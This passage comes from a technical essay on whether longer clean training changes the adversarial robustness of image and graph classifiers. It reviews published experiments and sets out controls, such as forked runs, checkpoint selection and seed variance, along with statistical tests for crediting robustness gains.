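This limit rises with every epoch, and Ennadir and colleagues conclude that more epochs make the network more vulnerable. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a higher limit allows larger changes to the output but doesn't cause them. Suppose a layer's initial and final weights both have norm 1. The layer's factor in the formula is 3 at the start and 3,072 after ten epochs, even if the norm stays at 1 throughout. Their experiments lasted 300 epochs, and by then the limit for two such layers would exceed $10^{180}$ times $\epsilon$. Yet the theory assumes that the weights converge to $W_*$, so their actual norms should level off.

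They point out that $(1+\eta L)^t$ can replace $2^t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. They describe this as roughly linear growth for small learning rates, but that is true only while $t\eta L$ is small. If $\eta L$ is 0.01, the factor after 300 epochs is about 20, compared with 4 under linear growth.

Their theory even gives the opposite trend under a different assumption. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, each layer's factor becomes

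$$(1-\mu/L)^t\,a_i + 2b_i,$$

where $\mu$ measures the least curvature of the bowl. This factor shrinks as training continues. The losses of deep networks are not generally convex, so this formula doesn't predict a gain in practice, but it does show that the loosening comes from how little the proof assumes about training.

Scaling up the weights of a final layer that has no biases raises $\gamma$ but changes no adversarial example, so the experimenter can learn little about robustness from $\gamma$ without comparing it with the margin.

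### Graph networks over 300 epochs

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer graph networks on Cora and CiteSeer for 300 epochs, repeating each experiment ten times. At every epoch they measured accuracy on the test papers with and without an attack. Ordinary accuracy rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then declined. At that peak, ordinary accuracy was already close to its final level, so they recommend stopping training there.

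Whether this decline counts against clean training depends on when the attacker changes the graph. Ennadir and colleagues used four attacks on links across the study.

| Attack | How it chooses links | When the change normally happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mettack | looks for changes that will most damage a network trained on the altered graph | before training |
| PGD for graphs | follows the gradient of a trained network's loss | after training, though an attacker can also use the result for training |
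| DICE | adds and removes links to mislead the network | either |
| Random | adds and removes links at random | either |

They don't name the attack used in the per-epoch test. If they trained the network on the original graph and ran a new PGD attack on it at each epoch, the decline is an example of longer clean training reducing robustness. If they used Mettack in the normal way, the network was trained on corrupted links from the start. Accuracy could then have declined because extra epochs made the network fit the false links more closely, which can't happen in clean training.

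These attacks are also much larger than the ones on images. They changed 10% to 40% of the links, or roughly 520 to 2,080 of the 5,208 in Cora. A neural network could lose robustness to changes of this size while becoming harder to fool with a few false citations.

Increasing the variance of the initial weights made the graph networks more vulnerable, as the theory suggests. On MNIST, ordinary networks with different kinds of initial weights had similar accuracy on unaltered digits, but their accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1 differed by up to around 60 percentage points. The scale and type of the initial weights can therefore affect robustness far more than a modest increase in the number of epochs.

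### Batch normalization and weight decay

In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, adding batch normalization removed or greatly delayed the late rise in robustness. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, that batch normalization makes trained networks easier to fool. They trained networks with and without it on unaltered images, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD.

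| Data and network | Epochs | Unaltered, without / with batch normalization | PGD, without / with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 50 | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 150 | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | up to 350 | 89.3% / 90.5% | 55.6% / 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | up to 350 | 91.7% / 93.0% | 40.3% / 28.5% |

These scores are high for clean-trained networks, partly because the budget was small. It was 0.03 on rescaled pixel values, which ran from about −2 to 2 for CIFAR-10. That is about 0.0075 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under two brightness levels.

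The two VGG8 rows for CIFAR-10 also allow a rough comparison of training lengths. After the longer run, accuracy under PGD was 2.7 points higher without batch normalization and 4.9 points higher with it, while ordinary accuracy rose by less than 2 points in each case. However, the longer run also cut the learning rate twice, and the networks with batch normalization started it at a higher rate. The gain therefore can't be attributed to the extra epochs, but there is no sign of a decline. On MNIST, Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks with batch normalization for either 10 or 40 epochs, and the two sets showed a similar pattern of vulnerability.

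Their PGD attack used cross-entropy and always started from the original image, so large logits could have weakened it. This would matter most for networks without batch normalization, whose logits can grow more easily, so the results could exaggerate the benefit of removing batch normalization. But those networks also did better under random noise, which uses no gradients. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, VGG8 scored 79% without batch normalization and 73% with it. At least part of the benefit is therefore probably real.

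Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, trace the problem to the averages that batch normalization stores during training and uses at test time to standardize the inputs to each neuron. Adversarial images shift those inputs, so the stored averages no longer match them. When Awais and colleagues calculated the averages from the test batch instead, the extra vulnerability disappeared. This is impractical for a system that receives one image at a time, and it means that the answer for one image can depend on the others in its batch. An experimenter who accidentally leaves a checkpoint in training mode would also be using test-batch averages, and could mistake the result for a gain in robustness.

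Weight decay increased robustness, the opposite of batch normalization's effect. Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST images to 56 by 56 pixels and attacked fully connected networks with a budget of 0.1. Adding weight decay raised accuracy under attack from 53.2% to 87.9% without batch normalization, and from 8.6% to 66.2% with it. Gradient masking probably does not explain the gain, because weight decay keeps logits small, which makes an attack on cross-entropy more effective. These results compare finished networks, and weight decay does not necessarily make robustness improve with further training. The CIFAR-10 network of Walker and colleagues lost robustness over a long run with weight decay.

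### Growing input gradients

A network can also become easier to fool if its logits respond more steeply to changes in the image. Galloway and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which stacking layers with batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. But the effect of steeper gradients depends on the margin, which is the difference between two logits. DeepFool estimates the distance to an error as the margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient.

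Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 4 and a gradient of size 8 at epoch 20, so its estimated $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary is 0.5. By epoch 2,000, the margin is 40 and the gradient's size is 100, so the estimated distance is 0.4. The gradient has grown more than twelvefold, but the network has lost only a fifth of its robustness.

The gradient of the loss is misleading because it falls from about 0.14 to about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ as the margin grows. An experimenter who tracked only this gradient would think the network had become almost insensitive to changes in the image. Tracking the ratio of the margin to the margin's gradient avoids both mistakes, but this ratio is only a local estimate and does not replace an attack.

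### Clean training from a robust start

A network that has never been robust has little robustness to lose, so the effect of clean training is easier to see in a network that has already been adversarially trained. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started with such a network to find out whether it could keep its robustness while learning a new task from unaltered images.

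They first tested retraining on the original task, using large adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They divided each network into 17 blocks, gave the last few blocks new random weights, and trained only those blocks on unaltered images for 20,000 updates. They then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy rose slightly when they retrained only the last block and the final layer, but suddenly dropped as they retrained more blocks. This suggests that most of the robustness lies in the earlier layers, which turn the image into features. The result is harder to interpret because resetting the weights erased what those blocks had learned before any clean training took place.

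In a second experiment, Shafahi and colleagues started from the weights of the robust CIFAR-100 network, which scored 22.76% on CIFAR-100 under attack, and trained it to classify CIFAR-10. They trained only the final layer for the first 10,000 updates, then all the weights for the next 10,000. They added a penalty to the loss for moving an image's feature vector away from the one the original network gave it. With a very small penalty, this is almost ordinary clean training.

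| Penalty on feature changes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Earlier layers frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With its earlier layers frozen, the network kept 17.70% robust accuracy, compared with 0.61% after almost unrestricted training. Freezing also lowered ordinary accuracy by 17 points. A moderate penalty preserved about as much robustness with a smaller loss of ordinary accuracy. All of these networks fell far short of one adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself, which reached 45.84% robust accuracy.

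With a batch size of 128, the 10,000 updates to all the weights amount to about 26 epochs, and nearly all the robustness was gone by the end. Shafahi and colleagues report only the final scores, so the loss may have happened much sooner. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues also predicts a fragile network from any initial weights, but only for two-layer networks on special data.

The change of task seems to have made the loss worse. When Shafahi and colleagues trained robust networks further on unaltered images from their original dataset, a weak penalty was enough to prevent most of the loss. With a penalty of 0.00001, robust accuracy fell from 22.76% to 21.83% on CIFAR-100 and from 45.84% to 45.31% on CIFAR-10. With somewhat larger penalties, it rose slightly above its starting level. The loss may have been smaller because the features already suited the task and needed to change less. But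 these penalties were at least 100 times the smallest one in the table, and without a run that had almost no penalty, we can't tell how much purely clean training on the same data would have lowered robustness.

*CARTL* (2021) reports a similar pattern when robust networks are transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. Fine-tuning only the last few layers on the new data improved both ordinary and robust accuracy, because the original features did not suit the new task well enough. As more layers were fine-tuned, ordinary accuracy kept rising, but robust accuracy quickly became negligible. A little clean training can therefore raise robust accuracy by correcting ordinary mistakes, even if more training destroys it.

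Another of Shafahi and colleagues' experiments almost produced a false gain in robustness. They added layers on top of the frozen features of a clean-trained ImageNet network and trained them on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under PGD was 0% with no extra layers and 6.61% with five. The larger networks fitted the training data perfectly, so Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the softmax had saturated and left the attack without useful gradients. When they switched to Carlini and Wagner's loss, which uses the logits directly, accuracy fell back to 0%. Networks built on features from a robust network stayed robust under the same change of loss.

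Fine-tuning can appear to raise the robustness of networks that were never robust. Çağatan and colleagues moved their clean-trained models to other image datasets, either training only a new final layer or fine-tuning all the weights. Per-image attacks reduced accuracy, relative to accuracy on unaltered images, by an average of 60% when only the final layer was trained and 49% after full fine-tuning. For SwAV on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of a quarter of a brightness level was 19.4% with only the final layer trained and 79.9% after full fine-tuning. This large gain was against a very weak attack, so it doesn't contradict the losses of robust networks at 8/255, where a clean-trained network already has almost no accuracy.

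### Longer adversarial training

Robust accuracy can decline after too many epochs of adversarial training, which is known as robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that more epochs instead improved robust accuracy when they trained on 20 million generated images, which give the network much less opportunity to memorize individual examples. Neither result shows what further clean training does, because every additional epoch trained the network on adversarial examples built against its current weights. Those epochs could improve robustness because the loss directly rewarded it, or reduce robustness on new images because the network had memorized the attacked versions of its training images. Clean training gives the network no attacked images to learn from or memorize.

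## What must be controlled before crediting the extra epochs?

Suppose robust accuracy rises late in a clean run, and the experimenter has regenerated the attack at every checkpoint and passed the rescaling test. Even if the attack is sound, the extra epochs may not have caused the rise. The learning rate may have dropped during those epochs, the network may have become more accurate on unaltered images, or the experimenter may have picked a checkpoint that scored well by chance. A run with another random seed might show no rise.

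### Branches from one checkpoint

The most direct way to separate these causes is to copy a checkpoint and continue training the copies under different conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, calls this a forked-run experiment. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) used this design to test how much the order of training data matters. It trained two copies of a partly trained network on the same data in different orders, then measured how far the error rose along the straight line between their final weights.

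To study robustness, the experimenter attacks the copies instead. The table gives invented results for copies branched from a checkpoint at epoch 200, all tested with the same attack.

| Training after epoch 200 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (frozen checkpoint) | 12% |
| 1,800 epochs, same settings, four data orders | 11–14% |
| 20 epochs, learning rate cut tenfold | 17% |
| 1,800 epochs, learning rate cut tenfold | 18% |
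| 1,800 epochs, no weight decay | 9% |

An ordinary run that cut the learning rate at epoch 200 would have shown robust accuracy rising from 12% to 18% by epoch 2,000. The branches show that five of those six points came within 20 epochs of the cut. The other 1,780 epochs added one point, which is less than the difference between runs with different data orders.

The learning rate can have a large effect. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tried several schedules for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the one with sudden cuts reached a lower robust error at its best epoch than any of the smoother ones. Cuts in the learning rate could also explain why, in clean training, the VGG8 networks of Galloway and colleagues did better under PGD after the longer run. Differences between seeds are an unlikely explanation, because the gains were nearly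 four and about seven times their standard errors.

The experimenter can also control for the learning-rate schedule by ending every training run the same way. From each of the checkpoints at epochs 20, 200 and 2,000, the experimenter can start a separate 20-epoch run in which the learning rate falls to zero along the same curve, then attack only the final networks.

Weight decay is easy to change at a branch and may strongly affect the result. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that weight decay largely determined whether and when delayed generalization occurred, and that many apparent differences between architectures came from differences in optimization and regularization. The study was about generalization, but delayed robustness could be just as sensitive to weight decay.

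Normalization is harder to change partway through a run, because adding batch normalization to a trained network disturbs what it has learned. The experimenter should train networks with and without it from the start, then branch from each. Batch normalization also requires a control for its stored averages, which change during training even if the weights don't. To isolate this effect, the experimenter can run a copy of the network over the training data with the learning rate set to zero, then attack the copy.

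The optimizer should stay the same too. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all weights, with the adaptive methods Adam and RMSProp in clean training on seven datasets. The optimizer had little effect on ordinary accuracy but a larger effect on robustness. Humayun and colleagues used Adam throughout, so the late rise in robustness they found may depend on the optimizer. They suggest studying SGD next.

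A single training setting can make a network more robust to one type of attack and less robust to another. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 lowered a network's accuracy from 95% to 84% on unaltered inputs and from 29% to 17% under attacks that only query its outputs, but raised it from 0% to 4% under transfer attacks.

Training several copies of one checkpoint can't replace complete runs with different seeds. Copies made early in training may end up with very different weights, but later copies tend to reach solutions with no rise in error along the straight line between their weights. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports an experiment where this change came after about 5 epochs. Copies made at epoch 200 will therefore probably resemble one another more than networks from different seeds do. The experimenter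 should copy several independently trained networks and average the results for each, so that five networks with four copies each count as five independent results rather than twenty.

### More images right to begin with

Further training can also raise robust accuracy just by correcting mistakes on clean images, because the network will still classify some of those images correctly under attack. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 images to show how much of a gain this can explain.

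| Unaltered images classified correctly by | Images | Robust at the earlier checkpoint | Robust at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkpoints | 780 | 195 | 197 |
| Only the later checkpoint | 120 | 0 | 28 |
| Only the earlier checkpoint | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 225 |

Robust accuracy rises from 20.0% to 22.5% between the two checkpoints, but only from 25.0% to 25.3% on the 780 images that both classify correctly. Changes in ordinary accuracy account for 23 of the 25 additional robust images.

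Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy is a quicker correction, and here it gives 25% at both checkpoints. But newly corrected images are often close to inputs the network misclassifies, so the ratio can fall even if the other images are as robust as before. If only 8 of the 120 newly corrected images stayed correctly classified under attack, the ratio would fall to 22.8%, even though robust accuracy on the 780 shared images would still rise slightly.

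The experimenter also can't predict robust accuracy from ordinary accuracy and subtract the expected rise. Without batch normalization, Galloway and colleagues' WideResNet was more accurate than their VGG8 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (94.6% compared with 87.9%) but less accurate under PGD (20.3% compared with 52.9%).

Results on the shared images should accompany the ordinary robust accuracy because the shared set leaves out images that the later checkpoint no longer classifies correctly, and a set shared by 20 checkpoints may contain mostly easy images. Reporting the number of images in each group makes both problems visible.

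### Choosing a checkpoint

The best of many checkpoints often scores highest partly by chance. Suppose robust accuracy fluctuates independently around 20% at each checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 1 point and no trend. The best of 20 checkpoints will then score about 21.9% on average. An experimenter who compared an early checkpoint with the best of 20 later ones would, on average, report a gain of nearly 2 points that training had not produced.

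Rice and colleagues found that choosing a checkpoint by its test score had made TRADES, a method of adversarial training, look substantially better than ordinary PGD training. The reported robust error for TRADES on CIFAR-10, 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint that its developers had chosen this way. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, the error was 50.6%. When they also chose a PGD checkpoint by test score, its error was 43.2%.

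The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of images and score it with another. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose the checkpoint. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

Choosing a checkpoint on one set of images and testing it on another removes the advantage of luck on particular images. But robustness itself may also oscillate, as it did in the MNIST networks that Humayun and colleagues started with enlarged weights. A checkpoint chosen at a peak may do well on new images too, even if robustness falls again soon afterwards. The experimenter should therefore fix the stopping time before seeing any robustness scores.

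Averaging robust error over a fixed window of epochs also makes the comparison less sensitive to fluctuations. When Rice and colleagues added unlabelled images to adversarial training, robust error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs but was 40.2% at the best epoch. They attribute most of this gap to fluctuations rather than a steady decline in robustness. A study of clean training could compare average robust error over epochs 190 to 210 with the average over epochs 1,980 to 2,000, as long as the experimenter chooses both windows in advance.

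### Testing one pair of checkpoints

Suppose the experimenter chose two checkpoints in advance and attacked both on the same 1,000 images. The network is robust on 60 images only at the later checkpoint and on 40 only at the earlier one, a net gain of 2 percentage points. The other 900 images have the same result at both checkpoints, so they don't favour either.

If the checkpoints were equally robust, each of the 100 images that changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. McNemar's test divides the difference between the two counts by the size of difference that chance would typically produce:

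$$z = \frac{60 - 40}{\sqrt{60 + 40}} = 2.0.$$

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4.6% of the time ($p \approx 0.046$). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from just above 0 to about 4 points.

This result only just passes the usual 5% threshold, and a small change to the formula reverses it. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) uses the square of $z$, which is 4.0 here and exceeds the threshold of 3.84. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, subtracts 1 from the difference first, to allow for the fact that the counts are whole numbers:

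$$\frac{(|60 - 40| - 1)^2}{60 + 40} = 3.61.$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.057, so the evidence is weak with either formula.

McNemar's test also treats the two sets of weights as fixed. Dietterich warns that it doesn't directly measure variation from the choice of training data or from randomness in the learning algorithm, such as the initial weights. He advises using it only when these sources of variation are likely to be small. Testing 10,000 images with the same proportions would raise $z$ to 6.3. This would be very strong evidence that the later checkpoint is more robust than the earlier one, but it wouldn't show whether other training runs would give the same result.

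Gains and losses can vary between runs. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a self-improvement method for language models, based on majority voting, with three random seeds and the same 175 problems. The model gained 20 problems and lost 11 with the first seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with the second, and gained 18 and lost 24 with the third. None of these differences would be statistically significant under McNemar's test, but an experimenter who had tried only the first seed might have reported an improvement of 5 percentage points.

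### How much robustness varies between seeds

The largest published differences between seeds come from networks with ordinary training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped each once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They ran a verifier on 100 test images per network. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while the standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. Matching networks on ordinary accuracy therefore does not ensure that they are equally robust.

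These differences look especially large at a budget of 0.007 because certified accuracy drops steeply around that value. The average fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so networks whose typical certified distances differ by only about 15% can have very different scores at 0.007. Their median certified distances would probably differ much less.

Some of the variation may also come from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training at a fixed accuracy, so the networks may have trained for different numbers of epochs. The verifier had at most five minutes per image, so some networks may have scored lower because they were harder to verify.

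Accuracy under attack seems to vary much less, although most published figures come from adversarial training. The table includes figures from *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025). The second paper used a version of CIFAR-100 with fewer images in some classes, and in the third the attacker may change only a few pixels. The standard deviations for Galloway and colleagues are calculated from the standard errors they report for five seeds.

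| Training | Data and measure | Runs | Average | Standard deviation, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | MNIST, certified | 10 | 54.3% | 28.9 | Le and Cao |
| Clean | Photographs of frost on Mars, certified | 10 | 39.1% | 11.8 | Le and Cao |
| Clean, without batch normalization | SVHN, PGD | 5 | 27.1% | 0.7 | Galloway and colleagues |
| Clean, with batch normalization | SVHN, PGD | 5 | 10% | about 2 | Galloway and colleagues |
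| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ attack | 4 | 43.1% | 0.6 | *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training* |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-100 variant, PGD | 5 | 22.3% | 0.15 | *Long-tailed Adversarial Training* |
| Adversarial, four methods | Sparse attacks | 3 each | 61.2–65.5% | 0.2–0.7 | *Fast Adversarial Training* |

A gain of 2 points would be large compared with the variation in most of the adversarially trained networks, but no larger than one standard deviation for the SVHN networks with batch normalization. Researchers studying longer training need to know how much the change between two checkpoints of a run varies from seed to seed, and none of these figures measures that.

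Repeating the attack can't replace repeating the training. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks and found almost no variation in robust accuracy, so the attack's randomness is a minor source of error.

Adding test images may not help much either. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks for 64 epochs each. The networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but most of this variation came from luck on particular test images. The quarter of networks that scored best on half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Le and Cao ran a similar test of certified accuracy and found a correlation of at least 0.966 between the two halves on MNIST. Some of the MNIST networks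 really were more robust than others, so testing more images would measure the differences more precisely but not shrink them. On the Mars photographs, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

Early checkpoints may vary more than late ones. Jordan estimated that, on an unlimited supply of new images, ordinary accuracy would vary by 0.52 points between networks trained for 4 epochs and by 0.033 points between networks trained for 64. If robustness follows the same pattern, a large gain in a single run may come mostly from an unlucky early checkpoint.

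### Treating each run as one result

The experimenter can calculate the change in robust accuracy for each independently trained network, then test the average change. If five runs give changes of +5, +3, +2, +1 and −1 points, the average gain is 2 points with a standard error of 1.0, as in the example with 60 and 40 images. But this standard error is uncertain because it comes from only five results. A $t$-test, which allows for this, gives a $p$ of about 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.8 points. With this much variation between runs, the experimenter would need about twelve runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

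*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends a way to combine variation across runs and test images in a single interval. For each seed, the experimenter repeatedly draws a new test set at random from the original images, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. The scores from all the seeds are then pooled to give the interval. To study longer training, the experimenter would instead pool the change in score between the two checkpoints. This interval describes the gain that one run might show, so adding seeds won't shrink it towards zero width.

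The experimenter should also decide in advance what to do with failed runs. Galloway and colleagues tried ten seeds for VGG13 without batch normalization. One did no better than chance on the training set, and they reported the first three successful runs. If long runs fail more often than short ones, leaving out the failures could make long training look better than it is.

### Matching results to conclusions

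A result shows no meaningful gain in robustness only if its confidence interval excludes every gain large enough to matter. A wide interval that includes both zero and a gain of that size is inconclusive.

Robust accuracy and the median minimum distance can also show different trends without either being wrong. Suppose the median stays at 1/255 while robust accuracy at 4/255 rises from 5% to 8%. This may be because a small group of already resistant images became even harder to attack. If so, the share of images with a measured distance above 4/255 should also rise by about 3 percentage points. If it doesn't, the fixed-budget attack has probably weakened at the later checkpoint.

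| Result | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed adversarial set rises, but accuracy under a regenerated attack is flat | The old examples have gone out of date, and robustness has not improved. |
| Accuracy under PGD rises, but accuracy under AutoAttack is flat | PGD has become less effective, probably because of gradient masking. |
| Robust accuracy rises, but is flat on images that both checkpoints classify correctly | The network makes fewer ordinary mistakes but is no harder to fool on the other images. |
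| Robust accuracy rises, but the median distance is flat | Some images have moved beyond the budget, but the typical image is no harder to attack. |
| Robust accuracy rises after a cut in the learning rate, but is flat in branches without the cut | The gain depends on the learning rate, not on extra epochs alone. |
| Robust accuracy rises in one run, but the average change across seeds is flat | The gain is specific to that run or due to chance. |
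| All measures rise across seeds, including in branches with unchanged settings | Longer clean training improves robustness for this architecture, dataset and range of budgets. |
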